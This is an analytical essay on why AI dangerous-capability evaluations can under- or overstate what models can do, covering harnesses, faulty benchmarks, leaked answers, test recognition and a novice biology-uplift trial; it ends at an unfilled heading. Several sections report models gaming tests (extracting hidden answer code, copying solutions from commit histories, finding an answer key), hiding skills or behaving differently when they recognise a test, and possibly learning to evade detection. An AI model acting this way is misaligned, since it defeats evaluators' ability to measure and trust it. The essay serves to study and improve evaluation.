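Much of the conflict disappears once we separate whether the model can do the test task from whether it could do the harmful one. A success shows that the model can do the test task, but the harmful task may be much harder. After a failure, if the evaluator knew that the model really couldn't do the easier test task, she could be confident that it couldn't do the harmful one either. But it may have failed only because of a bad prompt. Ruling a danger in therefore depends mostly on how realistic the test is, while ruling it out depends mostly on how well the evaluator elicits the model's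 abilities.

For misuse by people, elicitation doesn't have to be perfect. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse if they are better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous work out of the model. Evaluators have some advantages over attackers because they can test a version without safety training or train the model further on the dangerous task. They lose these advantages if someone steals the model's weights (the numbers that define it) or the developer publishes them. An AI system acting on its own is a harder case because it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out.

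Weak elicitation remains a practical concern. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described an automated test on which the model performed more than twice as well with experimental supporting software as with the standard software. Righetti noted that in the FutureHouse comparison, the human experts could use tools and the models couldn't.

A more recent rule-out is open to a similar doubt. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees with Anthropic that this model probably can't replace the rare specialists needed to create a novel chemical or biological weapon. But on a test of designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimate that human participants had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. The model's allowance of a million tokens, or fragments of text, cost about $50, while people had two to three hours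 of work that the reviewers value at roughly $150 to $250 an hour. The reviewers ask Anthropic to show how the score changes with a larger allowance. If it kept rising, the original score would be weak evidence of what the model can't do.

A positive control, a model known to have the capability, offers a more direct check. If the control fails under the same procedure, the new model's failure is very little evidence that it lacks the capability. In the invented test, the control would supply the 2% rate at which dangerous models score low.

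A few successful runs can't establish such a small miss rate. If the control passes ten times out of ten, the evaluator still can't confidently exclude a miss rate of 26%, because a procedure with that rate would produce ten straight passes about once in twenty tries. At that rate, a low score would favour "harmless" by only 2.3 to 1, instead of 30 to 1. She would need 149 passes in a row to exclude miss rates above 2% with the same confidence.

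A model far above the danger threshold is a weak control because it might pass even with careless prompting, so its success would give little assurance that the procedure can catch a model just above the threshold. In a hacking evaluation, the evaluator may be able to use a model that has already solved the task as the control. Nobody will run the real task for the gravest biological harms, so a control there can show only that the procedure detects skill at a safer substitute.

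### Early-warning tests

Developers also use low scores to decide when a model needs a full evaluation. An early-warning test is an easier or cheaper test that a model should pass well before it becomes dangerous. A pass leads to a full evaluation, but doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous. The developer sets the passing score low enough that any dangerous model would pass, and accepts that many harmless models will too. The less predictable the relationship between the two tests, the lower the passing score has to be, and the more often the developer will pay for an expensive evaluation that finds no dangerous capability.

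Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests designing these tests by working backwards from a "limit eval", the hardest test that evaluators could in principle run. For example, they could test whether a model can guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. Evaluators would then build cheaper tests of skills the task requires, so a model that failed one of them should fail the limit eval too. Karnofsky accepts that a model could pass the limit eval and still lack the dangerous capability in the real world. But since no harder practical test would remain, he thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

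The method depends on choosing skills that are prerequisites. If a step is unavoidable in making the weapon, a model that can't help with it leaves a gap that someone else must fill. A quiz about the same step is weaker evidence, because a model might do badly on the quiz and still give useful advice when a person describes a problem. AI models don't necessarily acquire skills in the order people do. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model with only some of the necessary skills might pick up the rest from material a user provides.

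They describe two ways the warning could fail. The dangerous capability might follow so soon after the early skill that both appear between two scheduled tests. More frequent testing would help. But the two might also appear together, for instance because a single advance in training produces both, and then no testing schedule would give any warning. A developer could still catch a misuse risk with a thorough evaluation before release, but that would be too late for a system that could escape control during training or internal use.

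According to Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes the FutureHouse test, came out in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview was scoring 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% that human experts scored with internet access. The high score didn't show that o1-preview was dangerous, but the reassurance in Righetti's example had lasted only a few weeks.

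### When developers can no longer rule a danger out

For several years, low scores were the main argument that models were safe to release. Transformer quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI control researcher, predicting that arguments based on a model's inability to do harm would fail within a year. That prediction has partly come true.

Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, was the first clear case at Anthropic. Its better scores meant that Anthropic could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model gave such help, and it described the extra protections it added as precautionary. "Not ruled out" covers a wide range of probabilities, including the 38% that the evaluator reaches after a high score in the invented test.

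By the time of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic was also finding it harder to rule out a different threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had planned to rule this out on benchmarks alone if a model scored below certain levels, but the next model, Opus 4.6, roughly reached those levels. The company relied instead on impressions of the model's work and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace such a researcher with existing or near-future tools, though some thought it might with sufficiently powerful supporting software. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* confirms that the conclusion rested mainly on this survey.

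Expert judgement can cover long, untidy work that a benchmark misses, and Anthropic's staff know the job in question. But as with any null result, we can't weigh a survey that finds nothing without knowing how often these employees would fail to recognise a model that had crossed the threshold. By Anthropic's account no model had crossed it yet, so there was no positive control to test them on. The company partly avoided the problem by preparing the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required, whether or not the model had crossed it.

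Something similar has happened with biological and chemical risks. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The threshold has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such attackers with novel weapons, and now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new hypothesis requires more of a model, so it is easier to rule out. Persistent serious errors in a model's advice could be good evidence that it can't replace a specialist, but little evidence about whether it would help a team that already has one.

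## How test scores come to misstate capability

An evaluator who uses a low score to rule out a danger, or a high score to establish one, has to know how wrong the score could be and for which models. She can allow for an error shared by all models by moving the cut-off, but she can't allow so simply for a hypothesis-dependent error, which affects dangerous and harmless models differently. Most of the errors that researchers measured in 2026 affected some models much more than others. The clearest measurements come from puzzles and programming, where outsiders can inspect and rerun many of the tasks.

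### Weak elicitation and test software

Evaluators test a model through a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and carries out its replies. A poor harness can stop a model from using skills it has, so weak elicitation lowers scores.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It doesn't test anything dangerous, but it shows this error unusually clearly because the same model played the same games in two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for the model to preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7%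 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
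| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The size of the error differs even between settings of a single model. The Standard harness lowered Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than 80 at low effort, so no single adjustment to a cut-off could correct it. Although the Standard harness understates Astra's ability, it separates the settings better than the Provider Adapter does. Its scores range over 45 points, while the Provider Adapter's range over about 3 because all are close to full marks. Some of the wider spread probably has little to do with skill, since Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with a little.

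Which harness is more accurate depends on what the score is meant to measure. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with its maker's own features. Someone misusing a model would presumably use those features, so a safety evaluator should care more about the Provider Adapter score.

People also compare scores from different harnesses without noticing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, in which Astra scored 62.7%. Astra leads either way, but the mixed comparison exaggerates its lead by 37 percentage points. The Next Web had published the same comparison in its own launch coverage.

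Sol's score itself understated what the model could do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Sol therefore had to work out each game afresh with every action. Changing these two settings raised its score on a public set of the games from 13.3% to 38.3%, not far below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra suggested the same conclusion.

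Evaluators have long known that test scores can misstate capability. METR's 2024 guidelines distinguish failures that are easy to fix from real limits on what a model can do. If a software bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds, the evaluator should fix the fault and run the task again, or even count the attempt as a success. If the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept, the evaluator should try to improve its performance on practice tasks but still count any failures on the final test.

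In its guidelines, METR treats poor results on easy tasks as a warning that elicitation may be weak. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a familiar model, or on a "password-locked" one, which researchers have trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. METR described its advice as informed guesswork and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

Improving the harness, the software that runs a test, breaks comparisons over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page of results on a programming benchmark, reports a significant upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Unless someone re-runs the older models, part of any improvement after that date may come from the harness.

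### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real open-source software projects, has a more serious fault in its questions. The model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and hidden automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function with a specific name that the description never mentions, so they reject working solutions without it.

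Faults of this kind lower scores, and strong models lose the most because a weak model would have failed many of the faulty problems anyway. The benchmark has 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the total, so a model that could solve every problem correctly would still score only about 84%, even if the other problems are sound. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, which left little room for a better model to stand out.

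Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the official solution or exact details of the description for some problems, which means the models had been trained on them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model identified it in its reasoning by recalling the project's release notes.

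The two faults make each other worse. A question with an unfair test would ordinarily lower every strong model's score by the same amount, but a model that has memorized the official answer can pass it while a model that is better at programming fails. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training, and stopped reporting them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in the previous eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human engineers identified 249 broken tasks, and human-supervised AI agents identified 200.

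If every broken task rejected every correct solution, no model could score much above 70%. Some faults instead raise scores, because the tests check so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Errors in opposite directions could cancel out and leave the average score looking accurate, but the wrong results on individual tasks would still make it harder to tell apart two models of similar ability.

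Models can also find answers while the test is running. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. The company had found some models copying solutions from commit histories, the records of past changes to a project's code.

Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a study by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Cursor found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the solution in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor sealed the commit histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Tasks with looked-up solutions had contributed about 55 points to the original score, but the score fell by only 14. On balance, the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks without looking anything up. According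 to Hyrax, the score of Cursor's own model fell by a similar amount. If all models' scores did, the restricted test would rank the models in the same order, but two models are too few to establish that.

The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a similar repair. Its version of the test hides each project's history from the model and blocks the main website where the solutions appear, but the centre warns that these fixes may be incomplete.

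In other cases leakage makes almost no difference to the score. Anthropic found that its first check had missed three improper solutions by Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. A better check flagged 11 problems in the version of the test where several copies of the model worked together. When Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct.

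### Cheating and how evaluators score it

METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to complete the software tasks that the model succeeds at in 50% of attempts. METR (2026) published results in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had caught cheating more often than any other public model tested in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

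The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

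All three rules for scoring cheating can mislead. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if the model could have done the task honestly, as Opus 4.8 often could in Cursor's study. Counting it as success overstates the model's ability if the shortcut exists only in the test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative about a strong model. In a hacking evaluation, breaking into the test environment may itself demonstrate the dangerous skill, so marking it as a failure could hide that skill.

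The rule for scoring cheating also affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. Counting Sol's cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of the published figure for Opus 4.6, though a fair comparison would apply the same rule to both.

This error varies with how often a model cheats and how much it gains by cheating. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, Smith's AI-generated news item about METR's results, reports that GPT-5.4, an earlier model, scored 5.7 hours when cheating counted as failure and 13 hours when it counted as success. If those figures are right, the choice of rule changed GPT-5.4's result by a factor of 2.3 and Sol's by a factor of about 24 or more. METR adds that the wording of the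 prompts and instructions can influence how much a model cheats.

METR did not regard any of the three time-horizon figures for Sol as a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The time horizons could not have settled this on their own. Two of the three would trigger a hypothetical rule requiring action at 50 hours, and the third would not. METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI also reviewed METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

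### Floors and ceilings

A test can't distinguish between models that fail nearly everything. In the Standard harness, GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 and Sol 7.8%. Sol gained 25 points on the public games when OpenAI changed two settings, so its low score did not mean that it was almost incapable of learning an unfamiliar game. A broken set-up tends to produce scores near zero, which look like the most reassuring result on a dangerous-capability test.

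Ceilings affect the strongest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, and describes both as the limit of what the tests can measure. Willison, a software developer who writes about new models, compares Astra with Sol, which scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. Astra's 21.5-point lead may understate the difference between them, because Astra might have solved much harder tasks if the benchmark had contained them. On ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, Astra scored 42.4% and Sol 30.3%, so a better model could still outscore Astra there, but it could only tie with Astra on ExploitBench.

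A ceiling is hypothesis-dependent when only dangerous models are good enough to reach it, because it then lowers their scores towards those of harmless models. How much this matters depends on where the danger begins. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at the skill level that earns 60% on ExploitBench. A model with full marks is past that point, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how far past. But if the danger begins with skills harder than anything in the benchmark, harmless and dangerous models can both get full marks, and no cut-off will separate them.

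### Gaps in the range of difficulty

A test can also lack questions of intermediate difficulty. Suppose a biology test has 50 textbook questions and 50 that only a few specialists could answer. A model that gets all the textbook questions right and none of the specialist ones scores 50%. If its successor also learns to do everything of intermediate difficulty, it will still score 50%, and an evaluator who thinks the danger begins in that range will see no change.

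Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a theorem in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and call the longest stretch without a question the maximum gap. If a model improves only within a stretch no wider than the maximum gap, then in the worst case no statistical method can detect the improvement. In that case, an evaluator who accepts a 5% false-alarm rate will catch the improvement only 5% of the time, however often she repeats the questions.

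The worst case is an improvement that falls entirely within a gap in difficulty between questions. The old and new models then have the same chance of success on every question, so each possible result is as likely from one as from the other, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the improvement covers a range of difficulty wider than the largest gap, at least one question must lie within that range, and the evaluator can detect the change almost for certain by repeating the questions often enough.

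Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks and found that 8 had gaps spanning at least a tenth of the difficulty scale. The widest gap, 22% of the scale, was in AMC23, a set of 40 mathematics problems. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems but still has a gap of 17%, so having many questions doesn't guarantee good coverage.

The theorem describes the worst case, and ordinary progress is probably easier to see. The researchers estimated difficulty with a standard formula in which a model's chance of solving a question depends on its ability minus the question's difficulty. Under that formula, a more able model has a better chance on every question, so its progress could never fall entirely within a gap. Gaps matter more if a model acquires one skill separately, for instance by training on a particular kind of task. The 25 benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, programming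 and medicine, so the figures do not show how common such gaps are in dangerous-capability tests.

A benchmark may also have questions at every level but too many at some of them. If two models do equally well on easy questions and differ on hard ones, a mostly easy benchmark will make them look closer than they are. Sun and colleagues prove that this distorts one model's lead over another by at most

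L × W,

where W is the average distance the questions would have to move along the difficulty scale to match the mix the evaluator cares about, and L is the fastest rate at which the lead changes with difficulty. If the true lead is larger than this, the benchmark must put the two models in the right order.

For ScienceQA, a set of more than 4,000 science questions, W is 0.178 when the evaluator wants an even spread of difficulty. If L is 1, the benchmark could misstate one model's lead over another by nearly 18 points, but it could not reverse a lead of 20. So it could be badly inaccurate and still rank two models correctly if they are far enough apart.

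Gaps in question difficulty take fairly little work to reduce. A language model rewrote existing questions to a chosen difficulty, and human experts checked the results. Adding three of these questions to each of eight benchmarks cut the combined width of the benchmark's three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

### Models that recognise a test

Deliberate underperformance is the clearest example of an error that depends on which hypothesis is true, because only a model that has a capability can hide it. A model without the capability will score low whether or not it detects the test.

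Even a small amount of concealment can make a test much less useful for ruling danger out while leaving it almost as useful for ruling danger in. On the invented test, dangerous models score low 2% of the time and harmless ones 60% of the time. If one dangerous model in ten now recognises the test and fails it on purpose, the rate of low scores among dangerous models rises to about 12%. A low score then favours "harmless" by only 5 to 1 instead of 30 to 1, while a high score favours "dangerous" by 2.2 to 1 instead of 2.45 to 1.

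Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, reach a similar result by asking which safety claims still hold when a model behaves differently during testing. A claim that the model can do something still holds, because the model did it in the test. Claims about how often it does something weaken, and a claim that some behaviour stays below a limit may be false. In their invented example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer's limit is 10%. If other evidence shows that testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25%.

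An evaluator could not detect those 20 points from an average score. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two models. One always shows a certain behaviour in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, and the other shows it half the time in both. Both average 50% over an equal mix of the two settings, and more runs won't tell them apart unless the evaluator scores each setting separately.

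For the most serious risks, there may be no ordinary use to compare a test with. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), on testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody is likely to be using AI models for yet. A model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

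Recent models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of both and found AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 would be guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did better than the company's older ones. Models also recognize tests without being asked. Anthropic found internal signs of this on 26% of SWE-bench Verified problems and in 16% of cases on a test of destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

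What models say is a poor guide to whether they recognise a test. In the test of destructive actions, Claude never mentioned that it might be under test. In the blog commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor but could often recognise them without saying so. The trend isn't steady, since Zvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this later model mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 or Mythos. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that mentioned tests about as often in most safety evaluations as in ordinary use, and cautions that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware.

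None of these figures measures how often models hide a dangerous skill. The best evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour concerns misconduct rather than hidden skills. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, in which a model took more covert actions when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

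Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. On BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark a question came from, then found the answer key and used it. Zvi agreed with Anthropic that awareness of being tested was not yet distorting that model's results much, but he expected later models to recognise tests more often and mention it less.

### Different models with identical results

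Two deliberately unrealistic models show how far test scores could misstate capability. The first is a look-up table that contains only the right answers to a biology test, so it gets full marks with no skill at all. The second is a capable model that detects questions from the test and passes them to a weak component, which gets them wrong, so it scores the same as a model with no skill. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't distinguish either model from the one it imitates, because the answers are equally likely from both, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly 1.

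Real models are not like the two invented ones, but an evaluator who dismisses the inventions should state the assumption she is making about how models work. Leaked answers make a real model slightly more like the look-up table, and test recognition could make one more like the second invention. To treat a high score as evidence of skill, she has to assume that the model hadn't memorised the answers. This is easy to defend if experts wrote the questions after the model's training ended.

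Treating a low score as evidence of low capability assumes that the model tried as hard on the test as it would for an attacker. New questions can't confirm this if the model can still recognise the style of test questions. Other evidence is needed, such as signs inside the model or the results of further training aimed at bringing out a hidden skill.

METR found Sol's cheating partly reassuring, because such open misbehaviour by the model suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model was honest or hiding its misconduct.

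### Causes and checks

| Cause | Direction of error | Effect on accuracy | Effect on discrimination | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Down | Very large in some cases, such as 36 to 81 points for Astra | Unpredictable, and worst when people compare scores from different harnesses | Run a familiar or password-locked model through the same procedure |
| Faulty questions | Usually down, but up when tests check too little | Strong models lose marks for correct work, or any model gains marks for incomplete work | Blurs differences between strong models | Ask experts to review tasks that models fail and a sample of those they pass |
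| Leaked answers | Up | Ranged from under 1 point to about 14 in the measured cases | Favours models that have seen or can find more of the answers | Write new private questions and block access to solutions |
| Cheating | Down, up or uncertain, depending on the scoring rule | From 11.3 to over 270 hours for Sol | Can change the order of models | Read the transcripts and report the result under each rule |
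| Floor | Down for models with partial skill | Makes partial skill look like none | Cannot separate weak models | Add easier tasks and check the harness |
| Ceiling | Down for the strongest models | Sets only a minimum for their skill | Cannot separate strong models | Add harder tasks |
| Gaps in difficulty | Hides improvement within the gap | Understates progress | None in the worst case, if the improvement lies within the gap | Map the difficulty of the questions and fill the largest gaps |
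| Deliberate underperformance | Down, and only for capable models | Can make a dangerous model look harmless | Weakens low scores much more than high ones | Compare test-like and ordinary settings, look for internal signs, and train the model to bring out hidden skills |

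## Biology benchmarks and the laboratory trial of novice uplift

Leaked answers, clumsy prompting and the other errors described so far make a model's score an inaccurate measure of its capability. What a model can do also differs from what a novice can do with its help. Researchers have measured this second difference most directly in biology, by having novices work in a real laboratory with and without AI.

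The Virology Capabilities Test covers troubleshooting in practical virology experiments. Test-takers get a question right only if they pick out every correct statement in a list, so lucky guesses are rare. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions from their own specialities. Righetti, who had called in 2024 for harder tests, wrote in a post for METR (2026) that this left it unclear whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. In the summer of 2025, he and Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial to find out.

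### What forecasters expected

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet would complete the trial's three main tasks, and 27% of those who also had AI. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

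Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%. The virologists' medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, and the superforecasters' imply that it would double the chance. Although the virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, they may have estimated AI's relative effect better, because some of their optimism applied to both groups and cancels in the ratio. This is only suggestive, since there were just 17 virologists.

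### How the trial worked

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with at most two weeks' hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) over eight weeks.

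All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were assigned to groups. The AI group could then use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For most of the trial, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the end.

The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The trial also included a warm-up in handling small volumes of liquid and a final exercise in measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included useless ones. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

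The team decided in advance that the main result would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. It counted the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions as failures. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind had ten participants or fewer. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. The team consulted the Forum on the study's design but gave it no authority over the design.

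### What happened

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks.

| Outcome | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio of success rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Handling liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
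| DNA assembly (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

Every interval includes 1, the value for no uplift. Cell culture came closest to a clear effect. If AI made no difference, a lead at least as large as the AI group's would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the AI group's lead was larger (80% against 63%), and a lead at least that large would occur by chance only 2.5% of the time. However, the team did not correct for testing several tasks. With four tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can approach 19%.

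The main result depends on very few people. If success at one core task were unrelated to success at another, the rates in the table would predict one or two completions in the AI group and about one in the internet group. The actual numbers were higher because the same few people tended to succeed at everything, and because nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture. Two more completions in the AI group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the team's own summary, also notes that one or two lucky participants could have shifted the result.

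### Which hypotheses the trial separates

The finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI gives no uplift. The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, in which case about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A non-significant result therefore had at least a 95% chance of occurring if AI gives no uplift and a 64% chance if it doubles the odds, so that result alone favours no uplift over a doubling by only about 1.5 to 1.

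The counts behind the verdict are more informative. Suppose for the moment that the success rate without AI is exactly 6.6%. Let p₀ be the success rate in the AI group if there is no uplift, and p₁ the rate if there is some specified uplift. With 4 successes and 73 failures, the likelihood ratio in favour of "no uplift" is

(p₀/p₁)⁴ × [(1 − p₀)/(1 − p₁)]⁷³.

For a twofold uplift, p₁ is 13.2%. Each success is half as likely without uplift as with it, so the four successes divide the ratio by 16. Each failure is about 1.076 times as likely without uplift, so the 73 failures multiply it by about 207. The ratio is therefore 13 to 1 in favour of no uplift.

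But the 6.6% comes from only five people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 14%. The same calculation would give only 1.4 to 1 if the rate were 4%, and about 340 to 1 if it were 10%. A fairer method fits the baseline separately under each hypothesis, using both groups' results together.

| Uplift compared with "no uplift" | Odds for "no uplift" if the baseline is exactly 6.6% | Odds for "no uplift" if both groups are used to estimate the baseline |
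|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 2.7 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 times | 13 to 1 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 times | 800 to 1 | 7 to 1 |
| 5 times | 49 million to 1 | 39 to 1 |

Allowing for uncertainty in the baseline greatly changes the last row. To accommodate a fivefold uplift, the baseline has to fall to about 1.9%. That predicts one or two completions in the internet group, which had five, and about seven in the AI group, which had four. The fit is poor, but far less than 49 million times worse than the fit of "no uplift".

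An evaluator who began with even odds between no uplift and a twofold uplift should now give the twofold uplift a probability of about 28%. If she wrongly treated the baseline as known, she would give it 7%. Had she begun with even odds between no uplift and a fivefold uplift, the size Vaccaro and colleagues suggested a safety study might aim to detect, she should now give the fivefold uplift about 2.5%. The trial was therefore precise enough to provide strong evidence against a fivefold uplift in completing the sequence, but far too imprecise to provide much evidence about a 1.5-fold uplift.

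Larger groups would help, but they would have to be much larger. The team used a formula to set its target of 75 people per group. With a 6.6% baseline, the same formula gives about 350 per group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling, and about 1,200 for a 1.5-fold uplift.

The counts are much stronger evidence against the forecast that 27% of the AI group would finish, because testing that forecast doesn't involve the baseline. If 27% were the true rate, four or fewer completions would occur about once in a million trials. But the median forecasts also imply an uplift of 2.25, and the evidence favors "no uplift" over that figure by only about 3.4 to 1. The trial showed clearly how many novices could finish with the help of mid-2025 models, but much less clearly how much difference the models made.

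### What the partial successes add

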